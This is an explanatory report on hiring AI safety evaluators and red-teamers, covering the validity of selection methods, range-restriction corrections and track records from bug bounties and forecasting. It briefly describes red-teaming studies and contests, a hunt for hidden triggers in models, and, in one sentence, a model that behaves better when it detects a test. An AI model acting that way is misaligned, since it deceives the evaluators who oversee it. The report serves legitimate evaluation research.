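### Why tests of the job itself do better

The four methods with the highest figures in the new column are all ones that employers usually build around a particular job. Sackett and colleagues interpret this with an old distinction between signs and samples. A sign is a general trait, such as intelligence or conscientiousness, that the employer thinks the job requires. A sample is behaviour from the job or something close to it. An employer hiring someone to read model transcripts could measure abstract reasoning, which is a sign, or collect a sample by asking candidates which of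 30 transcripts show dangerous behaviour. An interviewer can also collect samples second-hand, by asking candidates to describe a time when they found a fault that others had missed.

An employer who uses signs has to decide which traits the job needs and hope that the test measures them, whereas a good sample of the work draws on the right mixture of traits even if nobody can name them.

Research on health professions education also suggests that tests predict better when they match the outcome. *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education* pooled 100 correlations from 27 studies of tests in which candidates write what they would do in a difficult situation. The average correlation was 0.32 where the outcome closely matched what the test was meant to measure and 0.17 where it didn't. The individual results varied enormously, so neither average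 is much use for predicting the result at a particular school.

Work sample and job knowledge tests are unfair to people who have never done the work, so these methods suit employers hiring experienced people. A lab that plans to train physicists as evaluators would have to choose them some other way, or build a test around material that any physicist could learn in an hour.

### The spread between employers

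Schmidt and Hunter thought that how well a method predicts performance usually differed little between settings, and might not differ at all. Newer figures suggest larger differences for several methods. For structured interviews, the correlation with later performance ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80 per cent of settings. An employer at the bottom of that range would do no better than the average employer using unstructured interviews. In *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy were delighted, as interview researchers, that their method ranked first, but they called for more attention to the variation between settings.

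Part of the spread arises because the same label can cover different practices. Two companies can both say they use structured interviews when one has studied the job and trained its interviewers and the other has only written a list of questions. Quality matters for other methods too. Sackett and colleagues cite a 1987 meta-analysis in which assessment centres for management jobs predicted performance better when psychologists and managers assessed the candidates together than when either group did so alone. Studies also differ in what they count as performance, and many don't specify what supervisors were rating.

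A cautious employer might therefore choose by the last column of the table. Structured interviews have the highest average, but job knowledge tests, work samples and scored life histories all have higher low values. An auditing body that will hire one team and depend on it for years has good reason to consider those low values. It can also improve its odds by designing the interview carefully.

### From correlations to hires

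A validity of 0.42 sounds unimpressive until it becomes a number of good and bad hires. Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for the benefit of a hiring method. Compared with picking applicants at random, the gain per hire is

average gain = validity × average predictor score of the people hired

Both the gain and the score are in standard deviations, which measure how widely applicants differ. About two-thirds of applicants lie within one standard deviation of the mean. If an auditing body hires the top 10 of 100 applicants, their average score will be about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean (the value for a very large pool; with exactly 100 applicants it is about 1.73). Structured interviews therefore give an expected gain of 0.42 × 1.755, or about 0.74 standard deviations.

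| How the body picks ten from 100 | Average gain | Hires who are among the ten best | Hires who are worse than the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.74 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Work sample | 0.58 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.33 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Years of experience | 0.12 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| At random | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

With structured interviews, the average hire would outperform about 77 per cent of applicants, but two of the ten hires would still perform worse than the average applicant. Choosing the ten applicants with the most years of experience would be only slightly better than choosing at random.

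The calculation assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the score, that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and that everyone accepts the job. The last assumption looks doubtful because many employers want the same few people. If the top ten all declined and the body hired the next ten, the gain from structured interviews would fall from 0.74 to about 0.44. The first assumption could also be wrong. Perhaps all candidates above a certain score can do the work equally well, so choosing the highest scorers among them adds nothing.

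The number of applicants matters as much as the method. Schmidt and Hunter report that employers typically hire 30 to 70 per cent of applicants. An employer that filled ten posts from 20 applicants would gain only about a third of a standard deviation in performance from structured interviews, because it would have to hire half of them. A work sample given to 100 applicants yields a larger gain (0.58) than structured interviews with 33 (0.48). A body that can afford only one of a better test and wider advertising may do well to choose the advertising.

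Schmidt and Hunter also express the gain in money, reporting that one standard deviation of performance is worth at least 40 per cent of the average salary for the job. For an evaluator paid $200,000, that is $80,000 a year, so choosing by structured interview would be worth about $59,000 per hire per year and choosing by experience about $10,000. If two interviewers spend an hour with each of 100 applicants to make 10 hires, they use 20 hours per hire, which costs far less than the gain from structured interviews. For an outside expert who works five hours a year, however, that gain would be only about $150. But the 40 per cent rule comes from ordinary jobs, and one overlooked flaw in a frontier model could cost far more than an evaluator's salary.

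### The dispute over mental ability tests

Schmidt and Hunter treat general mental ability tests as the main hiring method. The tests are cheap, work for candidates with no experience, and predict how quickly people learn a job. Their validity estimate of 0.51 came from a study of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, where validity rose with the complexity of the work, from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones.

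The estimate has since dropped by more than half. Sackett and colleagues first reduced it to 0.31. Researchers studying this century's workers then reported an early estimate of 0.23, and the published version gives 0.22. They suspected that work had changed. Fewer people have manufacturing jobs and more people work in teams, so an employee's overall performance now depends more on cooperation.

The psychologists Woods and Patterson propose giving ability tests less weight immediately in graduate and professional hiring, and eventually dropping them (University of Surrey, 2024). Fairness is a large part of their argument. The average gap between White and Black candidates is 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) found that leaving ability tests out of a process that combines several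 methods usually reduces validity little or not at all.

*In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025), by Kulikowski, Cucina and four colleagues, argues for keeping the tests in both hiring and admissions. Several of the six had separately criticised the new estimates in 2023. That year, Ones and Viswesvaran defended the older corrections for range restriction in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, while others raised objections that would hold whichever correction was right.

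Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objected that the 2022 estimate combines simple and complex jobs. He also noted that the evidence for ability tests covered 88,894 people, compared with only 7,864 for structured interviews. Finally, he questioned how a local manager could act on the finding that structured interviews work best. She would have to develop a good interview, train people to use it and guard against their prejudices, when she could buy a ready-made ability test.

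The point about cost is sound, especially for an employer with thousands of applicants for rating work. The point about complexity is harder to assess. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes note that jobs have become more complex while the estimated validity of ability tests has fallen. They consider this a paradox and a reason to doubt the new estimates, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the old rule that validity rises with complexity.

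Cucina and Hayes's better argument is about what counts as good performance. Most of the research relies on supervisors' ratings. They report that one family of logical reasoning tests had a corrected validity of 0.27 against supervisors' ratings and 0.60 against work simulations, in which employees carry out set tasks. In four branches of the American military, the general entrance test predicted hands-on performance with a validity of 0.44. The supervisors' ratings and the simulation results had a correlation of only 0.20 before correction, so a method could easily predict one well and the other badly.

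In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues accept much of this. They say their conclusions apply only to supervisors' ratings of overall performance and that they never argued for abandoning ability tests. The remaining disagreement is partly about which kind of performance an employer should want.

An employer of safety evaluators may well want the kind of performance that work simulations measure. Finding planted flaws in a set of transcripts is much closer to a work simulation than to a supervisor's annual rating, so ability tests might predict it better than the 0.22 figure suggests. But some of that advantage could be illusory, since people who do well on one test tend to do well on another, and neither test measures how carefully they work day to day.

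### How far the figures apply to safety work

Neither Schmidt and Hunter's summary nor the 2022 revision covers AI safety evaluators, whose job barely existed when researchers collected the data. Applying these figures to hiring evaluators means extrapolating from other jobs, and the case for doing so is stronger for some parts of the job than for others.

Rating is probably the closest match, because a rater applies written rules to one item after another, much as many clerical workers do, and the employer can check the results. Evaluators who write code, design experiments and explain their findings have much in common with engineers and scientists. Sackett and colleagues see no clear reason why a job knowledge test for accountants should predict better than one for engineers, as long as each test fits its job. The same reasoning suggests that a well-made test for evaluators would have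 some validity, though it doesn't show how much.

One of Schmidt and Hunter's examples of a work sample is repairing a series of defective electric motors. The fault in a motor stays the same while the candidate looks for it, but a red-teamer's target changes because developers patch the model after each successful attack. An evaluator may also one day face a model that behaves better when it detects a test. A candidate who breaks an older model with a well-known trick has shown only that they know the trick. To find out whether they can invent a new one, the employer would need a target on which the known tricks fail.

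Job knowledge tests also go out of date quickly because the field changes so fast. Questions about how to attack a 2024 model may not help much in predicting who can attack a 2026 one, so somebody has to keep rewriting them. The pace of change is perhaps the best reason to give ability tests some weight in safety hiring, since evaluators have to keep learning and research has long found that these tests strongly predict how much people learn in training. When Sackett and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody had re-examined that finding in light of the dispute over corrections, so the estimate may also be too high.

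The published validity of 0.42 for structured interviews mostly reflects how well they predict supervisors' ratings, and supervisors rarely see which flaws an evaluator missed. An employer that most needs evaluators to catch rare flaws should check whether its interview scores predict how many planted flaws they find. The validity it measures is likely to differ from 0.42, in either direction.

Few employers have enough evaluators to check with confidence how well their hiring methods predict performance. Most therefore can't use scored life histories, because working out the weights requires large samples. For other methods, Sackett, Berry and colleagues advise treating the published averages as a guide to what is likely to work, not as an estimate for a particular workplace.

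An employer can combine the published figures with its own small study. Suppose a lab checks its structured interview on 43 evaluators and finds a validity of 0.10, after correcting for supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.65. The standard error of that result is 0.19, the same as the spread of true validities between settings, so the lab's result and the published figure of 0.42 get equal weight. The best estimate is their average, 0.26. A lab that relied only on its own study might have dropped an interview that was still worth using.

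This halfway figure is right only if safety work resembles the jobs in the published studies. If it doesn't, the lab should give its own result more weight. But that result is biased, because the lab hired those 43 people partly for interviewing well and doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed.

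## Range restriction and what can be learned from people already hired

Range restriction is the narrowing of differences among people already selected. It makes a hiring method look weaker among staff than it was among applicants, so a lab that compares its own evaluators may conclude that a test or degree doesn't matter when it mattered a good deal.

The British psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who got in (quoted in Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017, *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*).

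### How hiring on a test hides its value

Suppose a lab gives 100 applicants a test in which they look for dangerous behaviour in transcripts, and hires the ten highest scorers. The test has a true validity of 0.40. A year later the lab compares the ten people's scores with their performance, which we assume it can measure without error.

All ten did well on the test, so their scores differ little. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among the top tenth is about 0.41 times that among all applicants. Everything else that affects performance, such as patience or a good manager, still varies as much as it does among all applicants.

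A validity of 0.40 means that someone who scores one standard deviation higher performs 0.40 standard deviations better on average. Among applicants, the test therefore accounts for a spread of 0.40 in performance, and everything else accounts for √(1 − 0.40²), or 0.92. Among the ten hires, the spread due to the test shrinks to 0.40 × 0.41, or about 0.16, while the rest stays at 0.92. The total spread is then about 0.93, so the correlation between score and performance is 0.16 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.18. The test explains 16 per cent of the variation in performance among applicants but only 3 per cent among the people the lab can observe.

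A lab that kept the scores of all 100 applicants can undo this. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which the psychologist Robert Thorndike set out in 1949:

estimated validity = *rU* ÷ √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among staff, and *U* is the applicants' standard deviation on the test divided by the staff's. In the example *U* is 1 ÷ 0.411, or 2.43, and *r* is 0.177 before rounding. The formula gives 0.430 ÷ 1.074, which is 0.40 again.

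The formula assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the score and varies equally around that line at every score. If the test only separates hopeless candidates from competent ones, the correlation among the ten hires will be close to zero, and so will the corrected correlation, even though the test kept the hopeless candidates out.

The lab could also report how much performance rises with each extra point on the test. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Mendoza and Le, 2023) notes that this slope, unlike the correlation, stays the same when an employer hires on the test itself. If the lab measures test scores and performance in applicants' standard deviations, the slope is 0.40 among both the applicants and the ten hires. However, the lab could estimate it only very roughly from ten people with such similar scores.

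Better hiring doesn't remove the problem. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) describes a simulation in which university departments knew exactly how students' traits affected their later performance, and admitted the best 23 per cent. Even in that ideal case, range restriction limited what anyone could conclude from the admitted students.

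### When the employer hired on something else

Few employers hire on one test alone. Suppose the lab had instead chosen the ten applicants with the best interview scores, and gave them the transcript test only after they had started work. If interview and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 among applicants, the spread of test scores among the ten falls much less:

√(1 − 0.5² × (1 − 0.41²)) = 0.89

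Psychologists call this indirect range restriction. The interview favoured people who would do well on the test but also let in some who wouldn't, so the ten still differ on the test almost as much as the applicants did.

The test's correlation with performance may fall further than the spread of scores suggests. If the interview predicts performance only because it measures the same ability as the test, a test validity of 0.40 falls to about 0.36 among the ten. But if the interview also measures other useful qualities, and its own validity is 0.40, the test's correlation falls to about 0.28. The spread of test scores is 0.89 of the original in both cases, so the lab couldn't use it to tell them apart. Putting 0.28 into the formula above would give only 0.31, not 0.40.

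To recover 0.40, the lab needs the interview scores too. Pfaffel and colleagues also give Thorndike's formula for this case:

estimated validity = (*a* + *bc*(*U*² − 1)) ÷ (√(1 + *b*²(*U*² − 1)) × √(1 + *c*²(*U*² − 1)))

Among the staff, *a* is the correlation between test and performance, *b* between interview and test, and *c* between interview and performance. *U* is now the applicants' standard deviation on the interview divided by the staff's. In the example, *a* is 0.282, *b* is 0.231, *c* is 0.177 and *U* is 2.43, which gives an estimated correlation of 0.40 between test and performance among applicants.

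### The dispute over published corrections

Psychologists still disagree about how much range restriction has distorted the published evidence on hiring. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and compare the scores with the performance of those hired. In a concurrent study, which is quicker, they test current employees and compare the scores with their current performance. According to Sackett and colleagues, about 80 per cent of the studies in the published meta-analyses are concurrent.

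A study of current staff normally contains no applicants, so nobody can calculate *U* from it. For decades, researchers who pooled studies applied the average *U* from the applicant studies to every study. Sackett and colleagues argue that this was a mistake, because many employers in the applicant studies had hired on the test being studied, which narrows its scores the most. Current staff had usually been hired some other way, like the people the lab interviewed. Correcting their results as if they had been hired on the test makes the test look better than it is.

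Sackett and colleagues calculate that indirect restriction becomes serious when the test correlates at about 0.70 or more with whatever the employer used to hire, and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. Different kinds of hiring method rarely correlate above 0.50. The correlation can be higher when, for example, an employer changes test suppliers and tries the new test on people it hired with the old one. A test can also reach 0.70 if the employer used it in the hiring decision. If the employer adds two unrelated scores with equal weight, each correlates at 0.71 with the total.

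Oh, Le and Roth disputed these conditions in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (2023). Their reanalysis found that a correlation as high as 0.90 was not implausible, and they cited several studies in which hiring 30 per cent of applicants or fewer was not extreme. With both of those values, the spread would fall to about 0.64. They also objected that Sackett and colleagues had used a correction method that understates how much range restriction lowers the correlation. The method needs only the spread of test scores and assumes that whatever the employer hired on predicts performance only through what the test measures. This matters for the lab's interview, where the same spread of 0.89 went with a correlation of 0.36 in one case and 0.28 in the other.

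The critics' best argument is that leaving out the correction also means making an assumption, that staff vary exactly as much as applicants on every kind of test. An employer's failure to record how it chose its staff doesn't mean that it chose them at random. Oh and colleagues cite research in which the spread of ability scores among staff averaged around 0.70 of the spread among applicants, compared with 0.90 or more for personality traits. Kulikowski explains that this could happen even at employers that never use an ability test, because degrees and interviews both favour people with higher ability, and people tend to end up in jobs that suit their ability.

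Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they support correcting whenever they have the necessary information about applicants. They accept that restriction can be severe among current staff, but consider such cases too uncommon to represent most of the studies. Without the information, they would rather report a validity estimate that is a little too low than one that might be far too high.

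Both sides cite data on ability tests. Cucina and Hayes point to a 1980 meta-analysis in which the average correlation with performance was 0.23 in studies of applicants and 0.21 in studies of current staff, which suggests similar restriction in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that the 1980 analysis mixed employers who had hired on the test with employers who hadn't. A 1984 meta-analysis separated them and found average correlations of 0.34 for current staff, 0.30 for applicants whose scores the employer had ignored, and 0.26 for applicants whom the employer had chosen using the test. The drop from 0.30 to 0.26 is consistent with range restriction. But the staff figure is higher than both, and range restriction could only have lowered it, so the studies must also have differed in some other way.

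The largest correction comes from the psychologist John Hunter, who estimated in 1983 that the spread of ability among staff was 0.67 of the spread among applicants. He had no applicant data, so he used the spread among staff pooled from many jobs instead, although applicants for any one job probably resemble each other more than the whole workforce does. Two other researchers later reexamined hundreds of the original technical reports and got 0.77. Sackett's group then allowed for the greater similarity of applicants for the same job, which raised the figure to 0.86. When they applied Hunter's method with that allowance to a newer set of studies, covering about 38,000 people, they found that the spread among staff was hardly narrower than among applicants.

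The formula for direct selection would raise Sackett and colleagues' original estimate for ability tests from 0.31 to about 0.44 with Hunter's ratio, but only to about 0.35 with the reworked one. Hunter's correction therefore looks too large, but Oh and colleagues are right that making no correction will usually leave the estimate too low. Morris (2023), in a review of meta-analysis methods, warns that researchers often make such corrections without enough evidence that the data meet their assumptions.

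A later study, *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025), supports caution about correcting for range restriction. It compared nearly 6,000 existing and prospective customers of two large financial institutions and found that the same assessment predicted the same outcome about equally well in both groups. Correcting the existing customers' results would probably have overstated the assessment's validity. However, the study involved customers rather than employees, and the institutions had not used the assessment to screen applicants.

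In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) analysed 649 validity figures for ability tests from several periods. They found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike, and attribute this to rising education and employers' use of degrees as a stand-in for ability. Corrections for range restriction are now minimal in about three-quarters of cases.

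This finding matters for labs that mostly attract applicants with advanced degrees. When all applicants have already passed several rounds of academic selection, an ability test has fewer differences to detect, and its low validity in that pool is real. A lab choosing among those applicants should use the low figure. If the lab dropped its degree requirement and drew a wider range of people, the same test could become more useful.

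### False trade-offs among the hired

When an employer hires on the sum of two strengths, those strengths can appear to conflict among its staff. Suppose a lab adds each applicant's score for attacking models to a score for knowledge of biology, and hires the top tenth. Among applicants, the two scores are unrelated. Among the people hired, their correlation will be about −0.71, because anyone with a low biology score needed a very high attack score to get in, and vice versa. A manager might conclude that biologists make poor red-teamers and stop looking for people who are good at both.

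Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) gives the example of a school that admits students based on their combined test results, grades and sports performance. Grades and sports performance may be unrelated among applicants, but admitted students with low grades will tend to be good at sports.

The false trade-off also makes each strength look less valuable than it is. If attacking skill and biology each have a validity of 0.40, each will have a correlation of only about 0.10 with performance among the people hired. If the lab had hired on just one of them, the correlation for that one would be 0.18. The correlations are lower when the lab hires on both because staff who are better at one tend to be worse at the other, so the benefits largely cancel out.

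A useful predictor can even look harmful among people who have already been selected. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 university applicants, with an entrance test of validity 0.60 and school grades of validity 0.20, and admitted the top fifth on the sum of the two. In the simulated data, the test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. For grades, the assumed validities imply a correlation of about −0.17 among those admitted. A university that relied on that correlation would prefer applicants with worse grades.

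The lab can guard against this by including both scores in the same regression, which estimates how much each strength adds when the other is held constant. This works only if the lab recorded both, and often the second strength is an impression that nobody wrote down. For example, a lab that normally hires people with doctorates probably saw something exceptional in the few it hired without one. Even if those few now perform as well as their colleagues, a doctorate may still help predict how well an ordinary applicant would perform.

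### How many people a study needs

Even a lab that understands all this will probably have too few staff to learn much from them. The table below assumes a selection test with a true validity of 0.40, a performance measure without error, and a lab that hires one applicant in ten. The last column gives the number of staff needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation with a two-sided significance test at the 5 per cent level.

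| How the lab chose its staff | Spread of test scores | Correlation among staff | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By lottery | 1.00 | 0.40 | 47 |
| By an interview that predicts only through the same ability | 0.89 | 0.36 | 58 |
| By an interview with its own validity of 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 98 |
| By the test alone | 0.41 | 0.18 | 240 |
| By the sum of the test and an unrelated, equally good one | 0.76 | 0.10 | 780 |

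Real tests are often weaker than this one. With a true validity of 0.33, the published average for work samples, the lab would need about 70 people even if it had hired at random. Unreliable performance measures increase the number needed. If the lab hired on the test alone and judged its staff by supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.65, the correlation would fall from 0.18 to about 0.14, and the lab would need nearly 400 people.

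Few groups that test frontier models are that large. OpenAI said it used more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 and more than 100 to test GPT-4o. These experts covered many subjects and languages, so fewer of them did comparable work.

With the ten people in the original example, the lab would have about an 8 per cent chance of detecting its test's validity, and roughly a one-in-three chance of finding that people with higher scores performed worse. With 43 evaluators hired the same way, it would do only a little better. A typical correlation would be 0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.45. Correcting for range restriction would raise the estimate to 0.40 and widen the interval to about −0.3 to 0.8. The correction removes a bias but can't replace the missing information about rejected applicants.

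Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated admitting 100 of 1,000 applicants, with a true validity of 0.60. The correction for indirect selection was nearly right on average, but individual estimates ranged from 0.24 too low to 0.15 too high.

### What a small organisation can do

The easiest step is for the organisation to score every applicant and keep the scores, including those of the people it rejects. It can then calculate *U* itself. Sackett and colleagues warn against working out *U* from the share of applicants hired, as in the example of the ten hires, because the result is correct only when the test alone decided who got in. If an employer doesn't know how much its applicants' scores varied, they advise reporting the uncorrected correlation and saying that it is probably too low.

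The hiring organization should record everything that influenced its decisions, including interview marks and managers' impressions. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* studies medical students chosen on both school grades and an admission test. It corrects for both kinds of selection at once, using the variation among all applicants and the relationships between their scores. Pfaffel and colleagues treat the unknown performance of rejected applicants as missing data and fill it in many times with plausible values. In their simulations, this was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas when the outcome was simply success or failure. Both methods need a record of how people were selected.

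An organisation considering a new test can try it on current staff and on its next round of applicants at the same time, without using the scores to hire anyone. Sackett and colleagues recommend this because it shows directly how much less staff scores vary than applicants' scores. It requires little more than the applicants' time.

The organisation can also hire some people from around the cut-off. Suppose the lab with 100 applicants takes the top five on its test and draws the other five by lottery from the next 20. The spread of scores among its hires rises from 0.41 of the spread among all applicants to about 0.59, and the expected correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.25. The number of people it needs to detect that correlation falls by about half, to roughly 120, but the average hire performs about 0.07 standard deviations worse. That loss is small for an organisation that expects to use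 the test for years, though it may not want to accept it when hiring the people who give final approval to a model.

A lab can see how applicants perform without hiring them. In a study of learner drivers that Zimmermann and colleagues describe, people who failed the theory test took the practical test anyway. This let the researchers check a statistical correction against the actual result, and the correction did well. A lab could pay some rejected applicants for a day's work on transcripts with planted flaws. The results would show whether people with low scores miss more flaws, at least over a single day.

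Finally, small organisations can pool their data. It would take 24 teams of ten to reach the 240 people in the table, and they would have to use the same test and judge performance in the same way. They should calculate the correlation within each team before combining the results, because a team with high test scores and a model that is easy to break could otherwise make the test look better than it is. Oh and colleagues want psychologists to build large public collections of applicant data for this kind of work. AI labs may be reluctant to publish theirs, but an auditing body or government institute could hold the scores and release only the combined results.

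## Choosing people by track record

People who have done a job well usually do it well again, as long as their record covers enough work and the next job resembles the last. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where results on a few dozen scored questions predicted later accuracy better than tests of reasoning did. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for red-teamers or evaluators, so an employer who hires them for their past findings has to rely mostly on research about forecasters, stock analysts and software bug hunters.

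### Kinds of track record

Bug hunters have some of the longest public records. In a bug-bounty scheme, a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems, and some schemes now cover AI models. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, describes HackerOne, a platform that runs such schemes for hundreds of companies. A hunter's profile there lists how many flaws the person has reported to which companies, and recruiters can read it like a CV. Hunters also gain 7 reputation points for a report that leads to a fix, and lose 5 for one that doesn't apply and 10 for spam, according to Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*.

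Some contests distinguish between the strongest entrants better than others. In September 2025 HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day AI red-teaming contest with 11 tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one task and 72 solved all 11. An employer can conclude that those 72 are competent, but can't tell from the number of tasks solved which of them is best. The European Space Agency's contest to find hidden triggers in forecasting models gave each entry a numerical score instead. Of its 1,396 entrants, 230 submitted a solution. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports statistically significant differences between the top five teams.

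An employer should also ask which ranking a candidate is quoting. Many machine-learning contests show teams a public score while they work, then decide the winners on hidden material. Teams can tune their entries to the public score without getting better at the task. *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026) reports that rankings in a 2025 contest on understanding films changed substantially when the organisers switched to films released during the contest. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) found low agreement between public and hidden scores on one of the challenge's two tracks.

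Freelance platforms publish clients' ratings, which are often too generous to be useful. For *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited expert freelancers from Upwork to judge AI agents' work. All of them had a job satisfaction score of 100 per cent and a "top rated" badge or better. That may be a sensible minimum, but a score that everyone shares can't help an employer choose among them or show whether the rating predicts good judging.

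Some employers ask applicants to describe their own experience. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of its defences, mostly through a public application that asked about their experience of jailbreaking AI systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that Claude 3 Opus, one of the company's own models, scored the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and that Anthropic accepted the highest scorers. This process is cheap to run and open to anyone, but applicants can exaggerate, and a model given only their answers can't check them.

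Evaluators could also build a record by making forecasts. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, adds the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened for both "yes" and "no". If an evaluator gives an 80 per cent chance that a flaw will survive the next update, they score 0.08 if it survives and 1.28 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst, and anyone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.5. After enough forecasts, an employer can see whose warnings come true.

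### Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few published studies to estimate how good individual red-teamers were. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 paid American crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get AI assistants to behave badly by talking to them. The models are long obsolete, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

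About 50 of the roughly 300 workers made some 80 per cent of the attempts. That figure measures only quantity, and some of the work was poor. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per set of five conversations, so they had a reason to hurry. Some wrote one template and submitted it repeatedly with a few words changed.

Success was hard to judge too. Each worker rated their own attempts from 0 to 4, and three reviewers later rated a sample of 1,000. Agreement among the four raters was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. As a second measure, the researchers used an AI model to score how harmful each of the assistant's replies was, and took the worst score in each conversation.

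### Separating skill from the difficulty of the target

The workers attacked 12 versions of the assistant, some of them much harder to break than others, so a worker who happened to get the weak ones could look skilled. Ganguli and colleagues guarded against this by assigning versions at random. They also fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that splits each result into several parts:

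result = usual result for that version + effects of the worker's plan and platform + the worker's own effect + chance

The "plan" is how harmful the worker's stated aim was, and the "platform" is the website that supplied the worker. The worker's own effect is the estimate of their skill.

Suppose attacks succeed 40 per cent of the time on average against a weak model and 10 per cent against a strong one. One red-teamer succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts on the weak model, and another succeeds in 20 of 100 on the strong one. The first has more successes but is 10 points below the average for the weak model, while the second is 10 points above the average for the strong one.

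The method also allows for luck by pulling each estimate towards the average, most strongly for people with few attempts. If chance adds ten times as much variation to a single attempt as skill does, someone with 10 attempts keeps half of their apparent advantage, and someone with 90 keeps nine-tenths.

All this works only if people's targets overlap. If one person has attacked only model A, another has attacked only model B, and nobody has attacked both, there is no way to calculate whether the first person is better or model B is tougher. This is another reason to give red-teamers some targets in common.

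Adjusting a track record for more than the difficulty of the tasks can make it more useful. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared several ways of scoring volunteers who predicted political and economic events in 2018. Scores adjusted only for the difficulty of each question had a correlation of 0.28 with later accuracy. Adjusting for timing as well, since forecasting gets easier as the outcome approaches, raised the correlation to 0.36. A more elaborate model, which also gave extra weight to the questions that best separated good forecasters from bad ones, raised it to 0.41. The extra weighting made no difference in the 2019 tournament, so most employers could reasonably adjust only for difficulty and timing.

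Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were particularly effective. However, they fitted their statistical model to check their conclusions about the AI assistants, and didn't test whether those workers stayed effective. Anthropic published the attempts with an anonymous number for each worker, so a researcher could still split each worker's attempts in half and check whether the workers who did well in one half also did well in the other.

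### How concentrated findings are

Bug hunting is even more lopsided. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) examined a platform on which just over 700 people reported nearly 160,000 website flaws between 2015 and late 2017. The median hunter reported ten, and about 19 per cent reported only one. The most productive hunter reported more than 23,000, about a seventh of all the flaws. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) cites several earlier studies in which a small fraction of hunters found a substantial share of the bugs.

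The top hunter on that platform reported roughly 100 times the average number of flaws, a gap rarely seen in ordinary jobs. *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites research from 1990 in which the top 1 per cent of workers in highly complex jobs outperformed average ones by 127 per cent. Much of the difference between hunters probably comes from hours worked, automated tools and the number of easy targets they tried, so an employer shouldn't conclude from the counts alone that a few people are vastly more talented than the rest and worth finding at any price. Even if everyone were equally skilled, the counts would be lopsided if a few people worked full time while the rest spent a weekend on it.

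The newest figures on AI red-teaming, from the 2025 contest, look quite different. The median active player solved 10 of the 11 tasks. The 72 people who solved all 11 made up a third of the active players but accounted for only about 45 per cent of the solutions. Having only 11 tasks limited how far the best players could pull ahead. An open-ended search for flaws in a frontier model has no such limit, so the best people would probably account for a larger share of the results.

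### Regression to the mean

Anyone hired for an outstanding result is likely to do worse next time. An outstanding result usually takes both skill and luck, and only the skill carries over. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. For a group of people whose skill doesn't change, the expected size of the effect is simple to calculate:

expected next result = reliability × past result

If scores from one campaign have a reliability of 0.4, a red-teamer who scores 2 standard deviations above average can expect to score 0.8 standard deviations above average in the next. The person is still good, but a manager who expected another 2 may suspect them of slacking.

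A longer record reduces the problem because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The table gives the reliability of an average over several campaigns, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

| Campaigns in the record | Reliability of the average | Expected next result for someone averaging 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

Averaging 2.0 over several campaigns is much rarer than scoring it once. If results follow a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores at least 2.0 in a single campaign, and about one in 285 averages that over four. A lab that requires outstanding results over many campaigns may therefore find no one to hire.

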